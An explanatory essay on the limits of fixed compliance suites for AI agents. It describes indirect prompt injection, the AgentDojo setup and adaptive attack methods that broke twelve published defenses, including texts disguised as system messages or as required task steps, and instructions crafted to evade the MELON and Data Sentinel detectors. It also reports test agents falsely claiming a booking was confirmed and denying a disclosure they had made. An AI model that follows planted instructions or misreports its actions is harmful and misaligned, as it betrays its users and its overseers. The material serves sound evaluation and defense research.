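# Why passing fixed compliance scenarios says little about an AI agent's safety under attack

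## What does a fixed compliance suite check?

An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks by using tools such as email, files, a browser or a command line. Because an agent acts on the world, its developers add guardrails, which are any controls meant to stop unsafe actions, such as a filter on incoming text, a rule about which tools the agent may use, or training to refuse certain requests. Customers and regulators want evidence that the guardrails work. One common form is a pass on a fixed suite, a set of tests whose inputs and expected results the testers choose before they test the system.

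An imaginary email assistant reads a user's inbox, answers routine messages and can send mail in the user's name. The company that built it tests it on a suite of 300 scenarios. In most, the user makes an ordinary request or one the assistant must refuse. In some, an incoming email contains an instruction the assistant must ignore. The assistant passes all 300 and writes a correct log entry for every action. Now suppose a stranger wants the user's bank codes, knows the user's email address and will keep sending emails until one works. The company may want to infer from the test results how well the assistant would resist that stranger, but how much it can infer depends on what the scenarios and the log check measure.

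### How an outsider's text becomes an instruction

The model inside the assistant works on one long text, which begins with the developer's instructions, followed by the user's request. When the assistant opens an email, the software around the model adds the email's contents to the same text, and the model continues from there. If the continuation calls a tool, the software runs the call with the user's permissions. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a 2025 article from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), attributes the weakness of current agents to this mixing of trusted instructions and outside data.

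SQL injection is a similar problem, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. The fix is to send the command and the data separately, so that the database can never interpret the data as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025), David C explains why this fix does not work for language models. A model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and has no separate channel for commands. Developers can label the untrusted text, train the model to prioritize instructions over it, or screen it for suspicious passages. David C regards these measures as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that inherently lacks one, and thinks it quite possible that no one will ever fully solve the problem.

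An attacker exploits the gap by planting instructions in content the agent reads, so that the agent acts for the attacker. This is called indirect prompt injection, or agent hijacking. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it, and so influences a system they can't access. An attacker targeting the email assistant only has to send a message.

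A jailbreak is a different attack, in which the user tries to get the model to drop its own safety rules, for instance to obtain advice it would normally refuse. Willison (2024), who coined the term "prompt injection", complained that people were using it for jailbreaks as well. He reserves "prompt injection" for attacks on applications that join trusted and untrusted text, and "jailbreaking" for attempts to defeat the safety filters in the model itself. The untrusted text can also come from the user, who may type something meant to override the developer's instructions. This is usually called direct prompt injection. If the email assistant's test suite consists of forbidden requests from the user, it covers only cases where the user is the attacker and leaves out indirect injection, where the user is the victim.

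### Format tests

A format test checks that messages, records or documents have the required form. The Agentic Cognitive Governance Protocol (ACGP) includes a detailed set of these tests. It is a specification for software that monitors an agent's actions and decides whether to allow, block or halt them. ACGP's *Conformance*, dated March 2026, pairs fixed inputs with expected outputs. In one sample test, the program receives five quality scores with weights and must return the weighted total to within 0.0001. The specification gives the expected total as 0.8825, but the scores and weights yield 0.8860, so a program with correct arithmetic would fail the test as printed. Logs must also be append-only and tamper-evident, and operators must keep them for at least 90 days. Developers may run the suite on their own product, which must pass every test before they can claim conformance.

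None of the sample tests in the ACGP specification includes an attacker. The closest one concerns leaked secrets. Its input already states that a leak alarm has gone off, and the correct output is to halt the agent. The test deliberately leaves out the much harder question of whether the alarm would go off if someone had disguised the leak, because ACGP fixes the outputs of the scoring components to make results exactly repeatable. An earlier draft, from January 2026, had a security section, but it mostly checked that features such as encryption, multi-factor authentication and audit logging were present. Developers can already claim conformance, but the protocol is still in alpha, ACGP warns of breaking changes before a stable release, and adopters outside the project are hard to find.

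The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, has a format suite in regular use. The protocol's *SDK Tiers* sorts its official software libraries into three tiers. Libraries in the top tier must pass every applicable required test, and those in the second tier must pass 80%. In *One Spec, Ten SDKs, Zero Excuses*, Carleton (2026), a maintainer of the protocol at Anthropic, writes that the suite is meant to make the libraries compatible with each other and that its tests simulate attacks. But the suite tests libraries, and a library that delivers the text of an email to the model plays no part in the model's decision to obey a sentence in it.

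The email assistant's perfect log is one such result. The log stays perfect even if a planted instruction leads the assistant to forward a bank code to a stranger, as long as the entry correctly records the recipient, the time and the fact that a message went out.

### Scenario tests

A scenario test puts the agent in a scripted situation and checks that it behaves in a stated way. Accenture, the consulting firm, uses such tests in its Agent Gallery, a catalogue which, according to Accenture's *Overview*, holds more than 2,375 ready-made agents. Accenture's *Functionality Certification* describes the procedure. Testers run a curated set of prompts through the agent and its guardrails and calculate two rates:

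- the benign pass rate, which is the percentage of harmless prompts that the guardrails let through;
- the malicious block rate, which is the percentage of malicious prompts that they stop.

The agent passes if both are above 80%. Requiring both makes sense, because a guardrail that blocked everything would have a perfect block rate but be useless. Still, an agent can pass while nearly one malicious prompt in five gets through.

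The malicious prompts in Accenture's published examples include direct prompt injection, requests for stored passwords, destructive commands and attempts to turn a particular tool to harmful use. These adversarial tests are useful against a hostile user. But in every example someone addresses the request to the agent, rather than placing it in an email, web page or file that the agent opens while working for somebody else. Accenture notes that the list is not exhaustive. It also issues a separate security grade, for which its *Security Certification* mentions prompt-injection detection.

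Curated prompts take labor to write, and their writers may overlook whole areas of an agent's work. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) proposes generating the scenarios from an ontology, a formal description of an industry's concepts, roles and rules. For each regulation, the procedure produces at least one case in which the agent should apply the rule and one in which it should detect a violation. If a rule has a numerical threshold, such as the $10,000 above which American banks must report cash transactions, the procedure adds cases just above and just below it. Other scenarios test business calculations. For each action the agent may take, the procedure also generates adversarial scenarios, including prompt injection and attempts to talk the agent into skipping a compliance check. A language model judges the responses. An agent with a pass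 rate of 95% or more is approved for deployment, one between 80% and 95% goes to a human reviewer, and one below 80% is rejected.

Most of this is still a design. The software that would run the scenarios and the gate that would block a failing agent are proposals, the thresholds are illustrative, and no agent in the pilot reached 95%. Tuan and Sanyal did test the generation of scenarios. They produced 1,800 with four different methods and compared them with a checklist of 125 regulatory requirements. Suites from the ontology covered 48.3% of the checklist on average, leaving more than half of the requirements without a scenario. All four methods covered between 88% and 91% of a list of six attack categories. A category counts as covered if the suite contains a scenario of that type, so the percentage doesn't measure how many attacks an agent would resist.

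Scenario tests find real faults. Tuan and Sanyal describe a trial at a Vietnamese bank where an agent screening new customers missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list. In testing, they traced the error to a rule that dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. A fixed scenario is well suited to this kind of fault because the names on the list do not change when the bank corrects the rule, whereas an attacker may well respond to a correction by changing the next email.

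### Attacks, rates and threat models

The planted emails among the assistant's 300 scenarios are static attacks, written in advance and kept the same whatever system the company tests. An attacker designs or revises an adaptive attack using knowledge of the defense or its earlier responses. The stranger might subscribe to the same assistant, try a dozen versions of a message on it and rewrite the ones it ignores.

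The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that reach their goal. It depends heavily on what counts as one attack. Suppose the stranger sends fifty emails and the last one makes the assistant forward a bank code. The success rate per attempt is 2%. The rate per campaign is 100%, because a campaign is one attacker's whole series of attempts at one goal, and this one succeeded. The same assistant had a rate of zero on the company's suite, which counts each scenario as one attack.

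A test result therefore means little without a threat model, which states who the attacker is, what they control, what they know and what they want. For the assistant, the attacker might be a stranger who wants a bank code, knows which product the user has, and can email the user but cannot change the assistant's settings. A complete test plan also sets an attack budget, which limits the attempts, time, computing power, skill and inside knowledge the attacker may use. Even if nobody at the company wrote it down, the 300 scenarios have a threat model in which the attacker gets one try per scenario and must choose every word before interacting with the assistant.

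### AgentDojo

AgentDojo, a simulated workplace for agents, is still a standard test bed for measuring attack success rates. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) used it to compare 13 models from six providers. The first version, introduced in *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), has four environments, each with its own tools and invented data. A user task is a legitimate request, such as summarizing the day's appointments. An injection task is an attacker's goal, such as getting the agent to email a security code to an outsider. AgentDojo pairs every user task with every injection task in the same environment, and each pair is one security case.

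| Environment | User tasks | Injection tasks | Security cases |
| - | - | - | - |
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (team messages, web pages) | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel (flights, hotels, restaurants) | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking (payments, statements) | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

To run a case, the researcher supplies an attack function that takes the attacker's goal and returns the text to plant. AgentDojo inserts this text at marked places in the data, such as the body of an email the agent must read for its task. The agent then works on the user's request, calling the tools it chooses. Afterwards, separate pieces of code check whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the attacker reached the goal, for instance whether the security code left the mailbox. Debenedetti and colleagues used code rather than a language model for these checks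 because an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack the model checking it.

The suite produces three measures. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent solves when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which the agent solves the user's task without harmful side effects. The targeted attack success rate is the share of security cases in which the attacker achieves their goal. Each case normally allows only one attempt.

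The tasks and goals in AgentDojo are fixed, but researchers can change the attack text. Debenedetti and colleagues chose this design deliberately. They argue that a static set of attacks would be of limited use, since it is extremely easy to build a weak defense that stops any specific attack. Researchers can also run several attacks on each case and count the case as a successful attack if any of them works. This models an attacker who picks the best option each time, but the adaptation is mild because the attacker still chooses from a list written beforehand.

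AgentDojo has grown since 2024. CAISI added injection tasks for running malicious programs, stealing files in bulk and sending personalized phishing emails, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports over 900 task pairs. But the version in Inspect Evals, a public test collection hosted by the UK government, has only one built-in attack, a message that claims high priority over the agent's earlier instructions. A developer who runs it with the default settings repeats that static attack across hundreds of cases. On the original leaderboard, the attack succeeded in 47.69% of cases against OpenAI's GPT-4o of May 2024 and in 7.31% against Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet of February 2025. Neither figure covers the stronger attacks that US and UK government testers developed together, which Inspect Evals leaves out because they are not public.

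## What can be inferred from a pass, and what cannot?

Suppose the email assistant's 300 passes were all scored correctly. The company that built it would like to use them to estimate how likely the assistant is to fail next time. A standard statistical method does this, but only for situations like those in the suite.

### The rule of three

Let p be the chance that the assistant fails a scenario drawn at random from some large pool. If the company draws n scenarios independently, the chance of no failures at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. This shrinks as p grows, so a clean result is evidence against a large p. To get a bound with 95% confidence, the company finds the p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

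(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. Since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 300 clean scenarios, the bound is 1%. *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet* (Cook, 2010) derives the rule this way, and *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) credits it to papers from 1981 and 1983.

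The 95% describes the test method, in which an assistant with a failure rate of 1% or more would pass all 300 scenarios at most 5% of the time. How likely it is that the company's assistant has a failure rate below 1% also depends on what the company had reason to believe before the test.

Tightening the bound takes many more clean results. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the rule to suites of harmful prompts and finds that it takes 299 clean results to rule out a failure rate of 1% and 2,995 to rule out 0.1%. Some test designers now choose their sample sizes this way. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark of agents' reliability across different network interfaces, plans a few hundred runs per condition to support claims of less than 1% damage.

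All of this assumes that the scenarios were drawn at random from a pool, but the company's staff wrote them. At best, the 1% applies to the kind of scenario those people tend to write, which may not resemble what users send. It is an even poorer guide to what an attacker sends.

### From the average input to the worst one

For any input x, such as an email, let f(x) be the chance that the assistant does what the attacker wants after reading it. This is a probability because the model picks its words partly at random, so the same email can fail on Monday and work on Tuesday. Let Q(x) be the chance that the test includes x, and let A be the set of all inputs the attacker is able to send. Then

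average-case rate = the sum of Q(x) × f(x) over all inputs x

worst-case rate = the largest f(x) among the inputs in A

The rule of three bounds the average-case rate. An attacker who can search for an input that works cares about the worst-case rate, which can be 100% even when the average is low. Suppose that one email in 10,000 always hijacks the assistant and the rest never do. The average-case rate is then 0.01%. A random sample of 300 emails would miss the harmful one 97% of the time, but an attacker who found it would succeed every time they sent it.

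More generally, Kaur argues that finding no failures on inputs drawn from a distribution Q places no upper bound on the failure rate under a different distribution P, unless some further assumption links the two. All the failures could lie among inputs that are very rare under Q but make up almost all of P, and attackers have a strong incentive to look for such inputs. Kaur also compared two well-known sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled each other about three times as closely as they resembled the queries. However, those queries came from ordinary use, and nobody has published a large collection of real attacks, so we don't know how closely test prompts resemble real attacks.

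Developers can learn more about the worst case than a list of passes shows. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated f(x), the probability that a query makes the model fail, for each test query instead of recording one pass or failure. Many queries that the model usually refused still had a small chance of working. The researchers fitted a line to the tail of the distribution, using the ten riskiest queries in each test set, and extended it to predict the risk of the worst query in a much larger set. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. The method assumes that the larger set comes from the same source as the smaller one and that the adversary does not adapt, so it helps with rare inputs of a known kind but doesn't cover new kinds of attack.

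### Repeated attempts

An attacker usually doesn't know the best input and has to try several. If the attempts are independent and have success chances f(x₁), f(x₂) and so on, all k of them fail with probability (1 − f(x₁)) × (1 − f(x₂)) × … × (1 − f(xₖ)). The chance of at least one success is 1 minus that product, which Jones and colleagues call the aggregate risk. When every attempt has the same chance p, it becomes

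chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each email has a 0.5% chance of success, the stranger has about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 emails and 92% in 500. An assistant with that failure rate would still pass all 300 scenarios 22% of the time, if scenarios and attacks were equally hard.

| True failure rate per attempt | Chance of passing all 300 scenarios | Attacker's chance with 100 attempts | Attacker's chance with 500 attempts |
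| - | - | - | - |
| 1% | 5% | 63% | 99% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 39% | 92% |
| 0.1% | 74% | 10% | 39% |
| 0.01% | 97% | 1% | 5% |

At 95% confidence, a clean run of n tests is consistent with any failure rate p up to the one where (1 − p)ⁿ is 5%. The same expression gives the chance that n attacks all fail, so at that rate an attacker with n attempts succeeds 95% of the time. So 300 passes cannot rule out a 95% chance of success for someone who sends 300 emails, even if the emails are no more dangerous than the test scenarios. To show with 95% confidence that a campaign succeeds at most 5% of the time, the company would need about 58 clean tests per attempt in the campaign, or roughly 5,800 for a campaign of 100 attempts.

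### When attempts are not independent

Both formulas assume independence, and the direction of the error depends on how the attempts are connected.

Test writers often produce many scenarios from one template. An assistant that handles one of them correctly will probably handle the others too, so 300 such scenarios provide less information than 300 independent ones. The usual correction divides n, the number of scenarios, by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of scenarios per template and ρ is the correlation between them. With 25 per template and a correlation of 0.1, the 300 scenarios are equivalent to about 88 independent ones, and the 3/n bound on the failure rate rises from 1% to about 3.4%. Kaur, who applies this correction to prompt suites, regards it as a rough guide, but similar scenarios clearly make a clean result easier to get, so 3/n is too optimistic without a correction.

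On the attacker's side, similarity has the opposite effect. If the stranger sends the same email 500 times and the assistant always responds identically, the emails count as only one attempt, and the formula greatly overstates the risk. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes this fault in an experiment on repeated jailbreaks, where the stored responses in one condition turned out to be copies of a single attempt. Repetition helps an attacker only if the attack, the model or its defenses vary. The formula also overstates the risk when a company blocks a sender after a few suspicious messages.

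Some targets are harder than others, which matters when an attacker keeps trying the same one. Suppose half of the assistant's users have a setup that fails 1% of the time and the other half have one that never fails. Applied to the average failure rate of 0.5%, the formula predicts 92% success after 500 attempts. But the attacker can never succeed against half of the users, so the actual rate across users is just under 50%. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) uses such differences in difficulty to explain why success across a whole set of problems grows much more slowly with repetition than success on any single problem.

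Estimating a separate rate for each target produces an error in the opposite direction. A target that resists 100 attempts gets an estimated rate of zero, so the formula predicts that it will always resist. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on jailbreaks in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. When they used 100 attempts to predict the outcome of 1,000, the predictions were off by 12 percentage points on average, and none was above the true figure. Modeling how rates vary across targets reduced the average error to 1.7 points.

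For security, the most serious departure from the formula is that attackers can learn from failure. The formula gives the stranger's hundredth email the same chance of success as the first. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, use it to show that a 1% chance per attempt becomes about a 60% chance of at least one success over 90 attempts, but they warn that it may not describe adaptive attacks. Suppose the stranger's first email has a 0.5% chance of success, and the stranger learns enough from each failure to raise the next email's chance by half a percentage point. The chance of at least one success in 20 emails is then 66%, compared with under 10% if each email's chance stayed at 0.5%.

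A test record with no successes gives less assurance when an attacker can keep its progress after a failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies tests of whether an agent can complete a dangerous task whose stages must be passed in order. In its example, testers try each of four stages ten times and see no successes. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, it could make 169 attempts at single stages before its chance of finishing the task might exceed 1%. If it keeps the stages it has passed, it could make only 10. An attack on the email assistant might likewise have to get past a filter, make the assistant search for the bank code and then make it send the code out. A stranger who finds a wording that gets past the filter can reuse it while working on the next stage. Even the figure of 10 assumes that no stage ever becomes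 easier than it was in the test. The test doesn't check that assumption, and an attacker who learns from failures would try to break it.

### Well-formed records of bad actions

Format tests give even less information about attackers. Three hundred correctly formatted log entries support the claim that fewer than 1% of entries are malformed under similar conditions. They don't show what share of the actions an attacker caused, because an email triggered by a planted instruction gets the same kind of entry as one the user wanted.

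Records can also be false even when they are correctly formatted. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Baek, Noh and colleagues report a joint test by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea in which an agent had to book flights on a website. It clicked the payment button, did not check the resulting page and announced that the payment had gone through. It then created two calendar events with flight numbers, times, a reservation number and the status "confirmed", although the website had never shown it a confirmed booking. A check of the events' format would have found nothing wrong. Another agent told a customer about confidential risk flags on their account, then reported that it had not revealed them.

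Complete records are still worth requiring. Baek and colleagues could expose these false reports because they had a log of every tool call to compare with the agent's account. But someone has to make that comparison, because a format test does not include it.

### What a fixed suite does establish

Kaur argues against the view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless, and the same arithmetic supports Kaur's position. An agent that fails on 0.5% of prompts is about 14 times as likely to get through 520 prompts without a failure as one that fails on 1%, so a clean result is good evidence for the lower rate. If the rates are 0.05% and 0.1%, the safer agent is only 1.3 times as likely to do so, and a clean result is nearly useless for telling the two apart. A suite of a few hundred scenarios can therefore test for common failures.

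A failure is informative without any of these calculations. If the assistant forwards the bank code in one scenario and does it again when the tester repeats the run, it is capable of doing so, however many other scenarios it passes. The worst-case failure rate also can't be lower than the average over inputs the attacker can send, so a high average failure rate on those inputs means the attacker's chance of success is at least that high. A low average doesn't put an upper limit on that chance.

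Fixed suites are also the natural way to catch regressions, which are faults that a change introduces into something that used to work. The company can run the same 300 scenarios before and after each update and examine every case where the result changed. Small changes in the failure rate are much harder to detect. By Kaur's calculation, an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5% takes about 3,700 prompts per version.

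Other people can repeat a fixed test if they have the whole setup. The institutes in Singapore and South Korea agreed on the scenarios, agents and scoring criteria, but each built its own software to run them. On the Singaporean scenarios, the best agent met all the criteria in 58% of runs with Singapore's software and 35% with South Korea's. A certificate that names only the scenarios therefore omits other things that affect the score, such as the software.

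### Estimating accidental failures: the Singapore-Korea test

A fixed suite can estimate how often an agent will fail with no attacker present if the scenarios resemble ordinary use. Baek and colleagues tried to do this for leaks of sensitive data in the Singapore-Korea test, which the institutes published in 2026. They wrote 12 office and personal tasks, such as preparing welcome emails for new employees, processing a refund and turning internal support tickets into a public help page. The files contained information the agent had to withhold, such as passwords, health information and plans for legal action. Three agents attempted each task ten times with each institute's software, for 720 runs in total. Another language model played the user and scored the runs against lists of factual questions, and human reviewers checked a sample of its scores.

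None of the three agents was fully correct and fully safe across all the tasks. Between 15% and 58% of runs met every criterion, depending on the agent, the scenarios and the software. The agents met at least 74% of the correctness criteria and 80% of the safety criteria, but they usually missed at least one in a run. These estimates cover 12 tasks, and rates in a real office could be higher or lower. Still, they come from multi-step work with realistic tools, and they show that agents can leak data even when nobody is trying to make them.

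An agent that gives up early cannot leak anything, and a poorly designed test would count this as safe. Baek and colleagues therefore excluded a safety criterion when the agent never reached the relevant step, which happened for up to 19% of the criteria in one set of runs. In one case the agent read only the titles of software issues. The scoring model scored it as having protected the secrets in their text, but the human reviewer marked the criterion as untested. The email assistant's company should likewise check that the assistant opened every email that contained a planted instruction.

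An agent can pass every run of one set of scenarios and still fail often on a similar set. With Singapore's software, the best agent handled data safely in all 60 runs of the Singaporean scenarios. If these had been 60 independent trials, the upper bound on its failure rate would be about 5%, but they were ten runs each of six scenarios, so the true bound is higher. With the same software, the agent was unsafe in 22 of 55 completed runs (40%) of the South Korean scenarios. Both sets concerned data leaks in routine work, but different people wrote them.

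UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* summarizes an earlier exercise with more countries, which found a similar gap between chatting and using tools. Apart from a few subsets of the test, the highest safety pass rate for any agent in any language was about 57%, compared with about 99% in an earlier round of conversational tests. The participants caution that the models and topics also differed between the two rounds.

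In one Singaporean scenario, a customer asks about a delayed laptop and then presses the agent for the supplier's name and prices, which company policy forbids it to share. Two of the three agents completed the task correctly but broke at least one safety rule in every one of the ten runs with Singapore's software. The institutes intended the customer to be difficult but ordinary, but a competitor who wanted the supplier's prices could send the same messages.

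## What happened when defenses with good test scores were attacked adaptively?

A defense that stops every attack in a fixed test suite might also stop whatever an attacker tries next, but the suite can't establish that. Since early 2025, several research groups have checked by attacking defenses that had scored well, revising each attack until it worked or the budget ran out.

In the broadest of these tests, 14 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions attacked 12 recent defenses (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second*). The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defenses. The new attacks broke all 12, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

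### Twelve defenses in four families

Prompting defenses change the text the model reads. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text so that the model does not lose track of the request. RPO adds a protective prompt that its developers optimized against a collection of known jailbreaks.

Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign are defenses that train a model further on generated examples of attacks, in the hope that it will also learn to resist attacks it has not seen.

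Filtering defenses add a separate detector that labels incoming or outgoing text as safe or unsafe, and they leave the model unchanged. PromptGuard, PIGuard, Google's Model Armor and Protect AI's detector work this way.

Secret-knowledge defenses rely on something the attacker presumably doesn't know. Data Sentinel gives the incoming text to a detector model, with an instruction to ignore the text and repeat a secret key. If the model doesn't repeat the key, the text has probably interfered with the instruction. MELON runs the agent twice, replacing the user's request in the second run with a request to summarize the tool outputs. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the call probably came from the tool outputs rather than the user's request.

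RPO and Circuit Breakers are meant to stop jailbreaks, and the other ten defenses mainly prompt injection. All 12 defenses work on the model or the text around it. Nasr and colleagues left out designs that set the agent's plan before it reads any outside data, because most of their chosen attack goals could not succeed against such designs.

### How the attacks searched

All of Nasr and colleagues' attacks repeat four steps: propose candidate texts, score them by trying them on the defended system, select the promising ones, and update whatever produces the next batch. They ran this loop in four ways and did not need a fundamentally new attack.

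The gradient version requires access to the model's internal parameters, which it uses to calculate what wording changes would make the attacker's desired output more likely. Nasr and colleagues consider this method unreliable for language models and used it only on RPO. In the reinforcement-learning version, an attacking model writes a text, receives the response and a score, and tries again, for five rounds per session. After 32 sessions on the same case, a training step makes the attacking model more likely to write the kinds of text that scored well. Nasr and colleagues used this version on RPO, Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Data Sentinel.

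For the other eight defenses, they used an evolutionary search. It kept a pool of past attempts, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote a few of them at each step. Another model also rated each attempt from 1 to 10, because success or failure alone doesn't distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt. The search could make up to 800 queries per scenario. In the fourth version of the loop, people proposed and selected the attempts themselves.

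The attacks used different information. The gradient attack had full access to the model. The reinforcement-learning attacks used the probabilities the model assigned to particular words. The evolutionary search used the agent's outputs and, when it attacked a filter, the filter's confidence score. Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit on computing power.

An automated attacker can also raise its score without reaching its goal. In the tests of StruQ, the attacking model raised its score by repeating a string many times, which proved nothing about the defense. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked the successful attacks by hand.

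### The human competition

More than 500 people took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes and 40 challenges, each based on one pair of tasks from AgentDojo. Competitors wrote text to plant in the agent's data, then watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it worked. The organizers hid the names of the models and did not tell competitors that a defense might be present. Shorter successful texts earned more points, so people had a reason to keep refining attacks that already worked.

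Most submissions from human competitors failed. Against MELON, between 0% and 2.4% of submissions succeeded, depending on the model. But at least one competitor succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that Nasr and colleagues used to compare people with the automated search, which succeeded in 69% of them.

That comparison favors the humans, since up to several hundred people worked on a scenario and the search ran only once. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75% of them, and the other two did worse than the search.

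The success rate per submission was a poor measure of the defenses. It was higher with Spotlighting than without it for four of the six models, rising from 28.8% to 43.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. This is weak evidence that Spotlighting helps attackers, because competitors ranged from experts to beginners, some may have submitted the same text repeatedly, and the mix of competitors and submissions could differ between the two challenges.

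### Static and adaptive results compared

The table shows the results of the evolutionary search on 80 AgentDojo scenarios. In each cell, the first number is the share of scenarios in which AgentDojo's standard static attack succeeded. The second is the share in which the search found at least one text that worked, so it is a rate per campaign. MetaSecAlign 70B is Llama 3.3 70B with defensive training, so comparing the last two columns shows the effect of that training.

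| Added defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | Llama 3.3 70B | MetaSecAlign 70B |
| - | - | - | - | - |
| None | 30% → 100% | 0% → 75% | 35% → 100% | 5% → 96% |
| Spotlighting | 28% → 99% | 0% → 47% | 28% → 99% | 1% → 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% → 95% | 0% → 69% | 25% → 100% | 4% → 99% |
| Protect AI | 15% → 90% | 0% → 81% | 31% → 94% | 6% → 94% |
| PromptGuard | 26% → 94% | 0% → 75% | 35% → 99% | 4% → 95% |
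| Model Armor | 28% → 90% | 0% → 56% | 33% → 82% | 4% → 82% |
| PIGuard | 0% → 71% | 0% → 49% | 1% → 61% | 0% → 64% |
| MELON | 0% → 89% | 0% → 71% | 23% → 95% | 0% → 84% |

According to the paper's summary, static attacks on Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded over 95% of the time. The 1% figure comes from Spotlighting on MetaSecAlign 70B, a model that already had defensive training. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting reduced the success rate of static attacks only from 30% to 28%. So a defense's good score may not hold for another model, even against the same attack, and it may not hold against a new attack.

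MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% success rate for AgentDojo's static attacks. Nasr and colleagues measured 5% with the standard template and 96% with their search. The static attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without an added defense, so all eight configurations would have scored perfectly on a fixed suite built on that attack. The search hijacked the same configurations in 47% to 81% of scenarios.

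Nasr and colleagues conclude that the prompting defenses made the agent no more robust. For GPT-5 Mini that conclusion seems too strong, since the search succeeded in 75% of scenarios without Spotlighting and 47% with it. But results vary a good deal between runs of the search, and each configuration had only one run.

The four defenses outside the table did no better. Reinforcement learning bypassed RPO in 98% of cases and Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Data Sentinel in all of them.

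### Why each family failed

Prompting defenses remind the model to concentrate on the user's task, on the assumption that injections work by distracting it. Many successful attacks instead presented the attacker's goal as a step that the user's task required, and a reminder does little to stop those.

Defenses based on training taught the model to resist the attacks in the training data, but the new attacks looked different. Most of the successful ones imitated messages from the system. Adding stronger attacks to the training data does not necessarily fix this. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on injections generated by an adaptive attacker. The attacker had settled on two templates that worked, and the model learned to recognize those. The success rate of one family of attacks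 that the model had not seen in training rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

A filter has to classify a text largely out of context. Many of the successful texts read like routine office notes, with no obvious attempt to override anything. A stricter filter would catch more of them but also block more legitimate text. PIGuard resisted the attacks best, but with it Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 39% of ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without it. Combining several filters did not stop the attacks either, though Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

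Secret-knowledge defenses fail when an attack does not disturb the hidden test. The attack on Data Sentinel redefined the task in terms close to the original, and the detector kept repeating its key. Against MELON, an attacker needs an instruction that takes effect in the real run but not in the second run. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search found such instructions in 76% of scenarios without any information about how MELON worked. When Nasr and colleagues gave it a description of the defense, it produced instructions that applied only under certain conditions, and the rate rose to 95%.

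He et al. offer one explanation for all four families. Each defense checks whether the outside text looks or behaves like an injection, and the attacker controls that text. None checks whether the agent's next action follows from the user's request, which the attacker cannot rewrite. This explanation fits the failures well, though a request such as "do what this email asks" would provide little basis for such a check.

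### The precedent of image classifiers

Some of the same researchers had already seen this happen with image classifiers. An adversarial example is an input, often an image with changes too small to notice, that makes a classifier give the wrong answer. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting such images. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke further defenses in 2018, as did Tramèr and others in 2020. Nasr and colleagues, who include Carlini and Tramèr, recall that simple variants of known attacks regularly defeated defenses from leading conferences. Training on a fixed set of altered images did not help for long. Models became meaningfully robust only when new attacks were generated against them throughout training, and only to the kind of attack used there. Algorithms that needed little computation broke image classifiers far better than any person could, but in 2025 skilled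 people were still often better than algorithms at attacking language models.

### Three more studies

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) had reached a similar result seven months earlier in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. They tested eight defenses on agents built from two small models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 3 8B, using 100 cases from the InjecAgent benchmark. The defenses were three detectors, four changes to the input and one form of training. The attacker had full access to the agent and the defense, and used gradients to choose a string of characters that made the agent likely to call the attacker's tool.

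Every adaptive attack succeeded in more than half of the cases. Ordinary injections had worked on the Llama agent only 9% of the time, even with no defense. The attacks on detectors also aimed to make the detector label the text as harmless. One detector had flagged 61% of the original injections but only 1% to 10% of the adapted ones.

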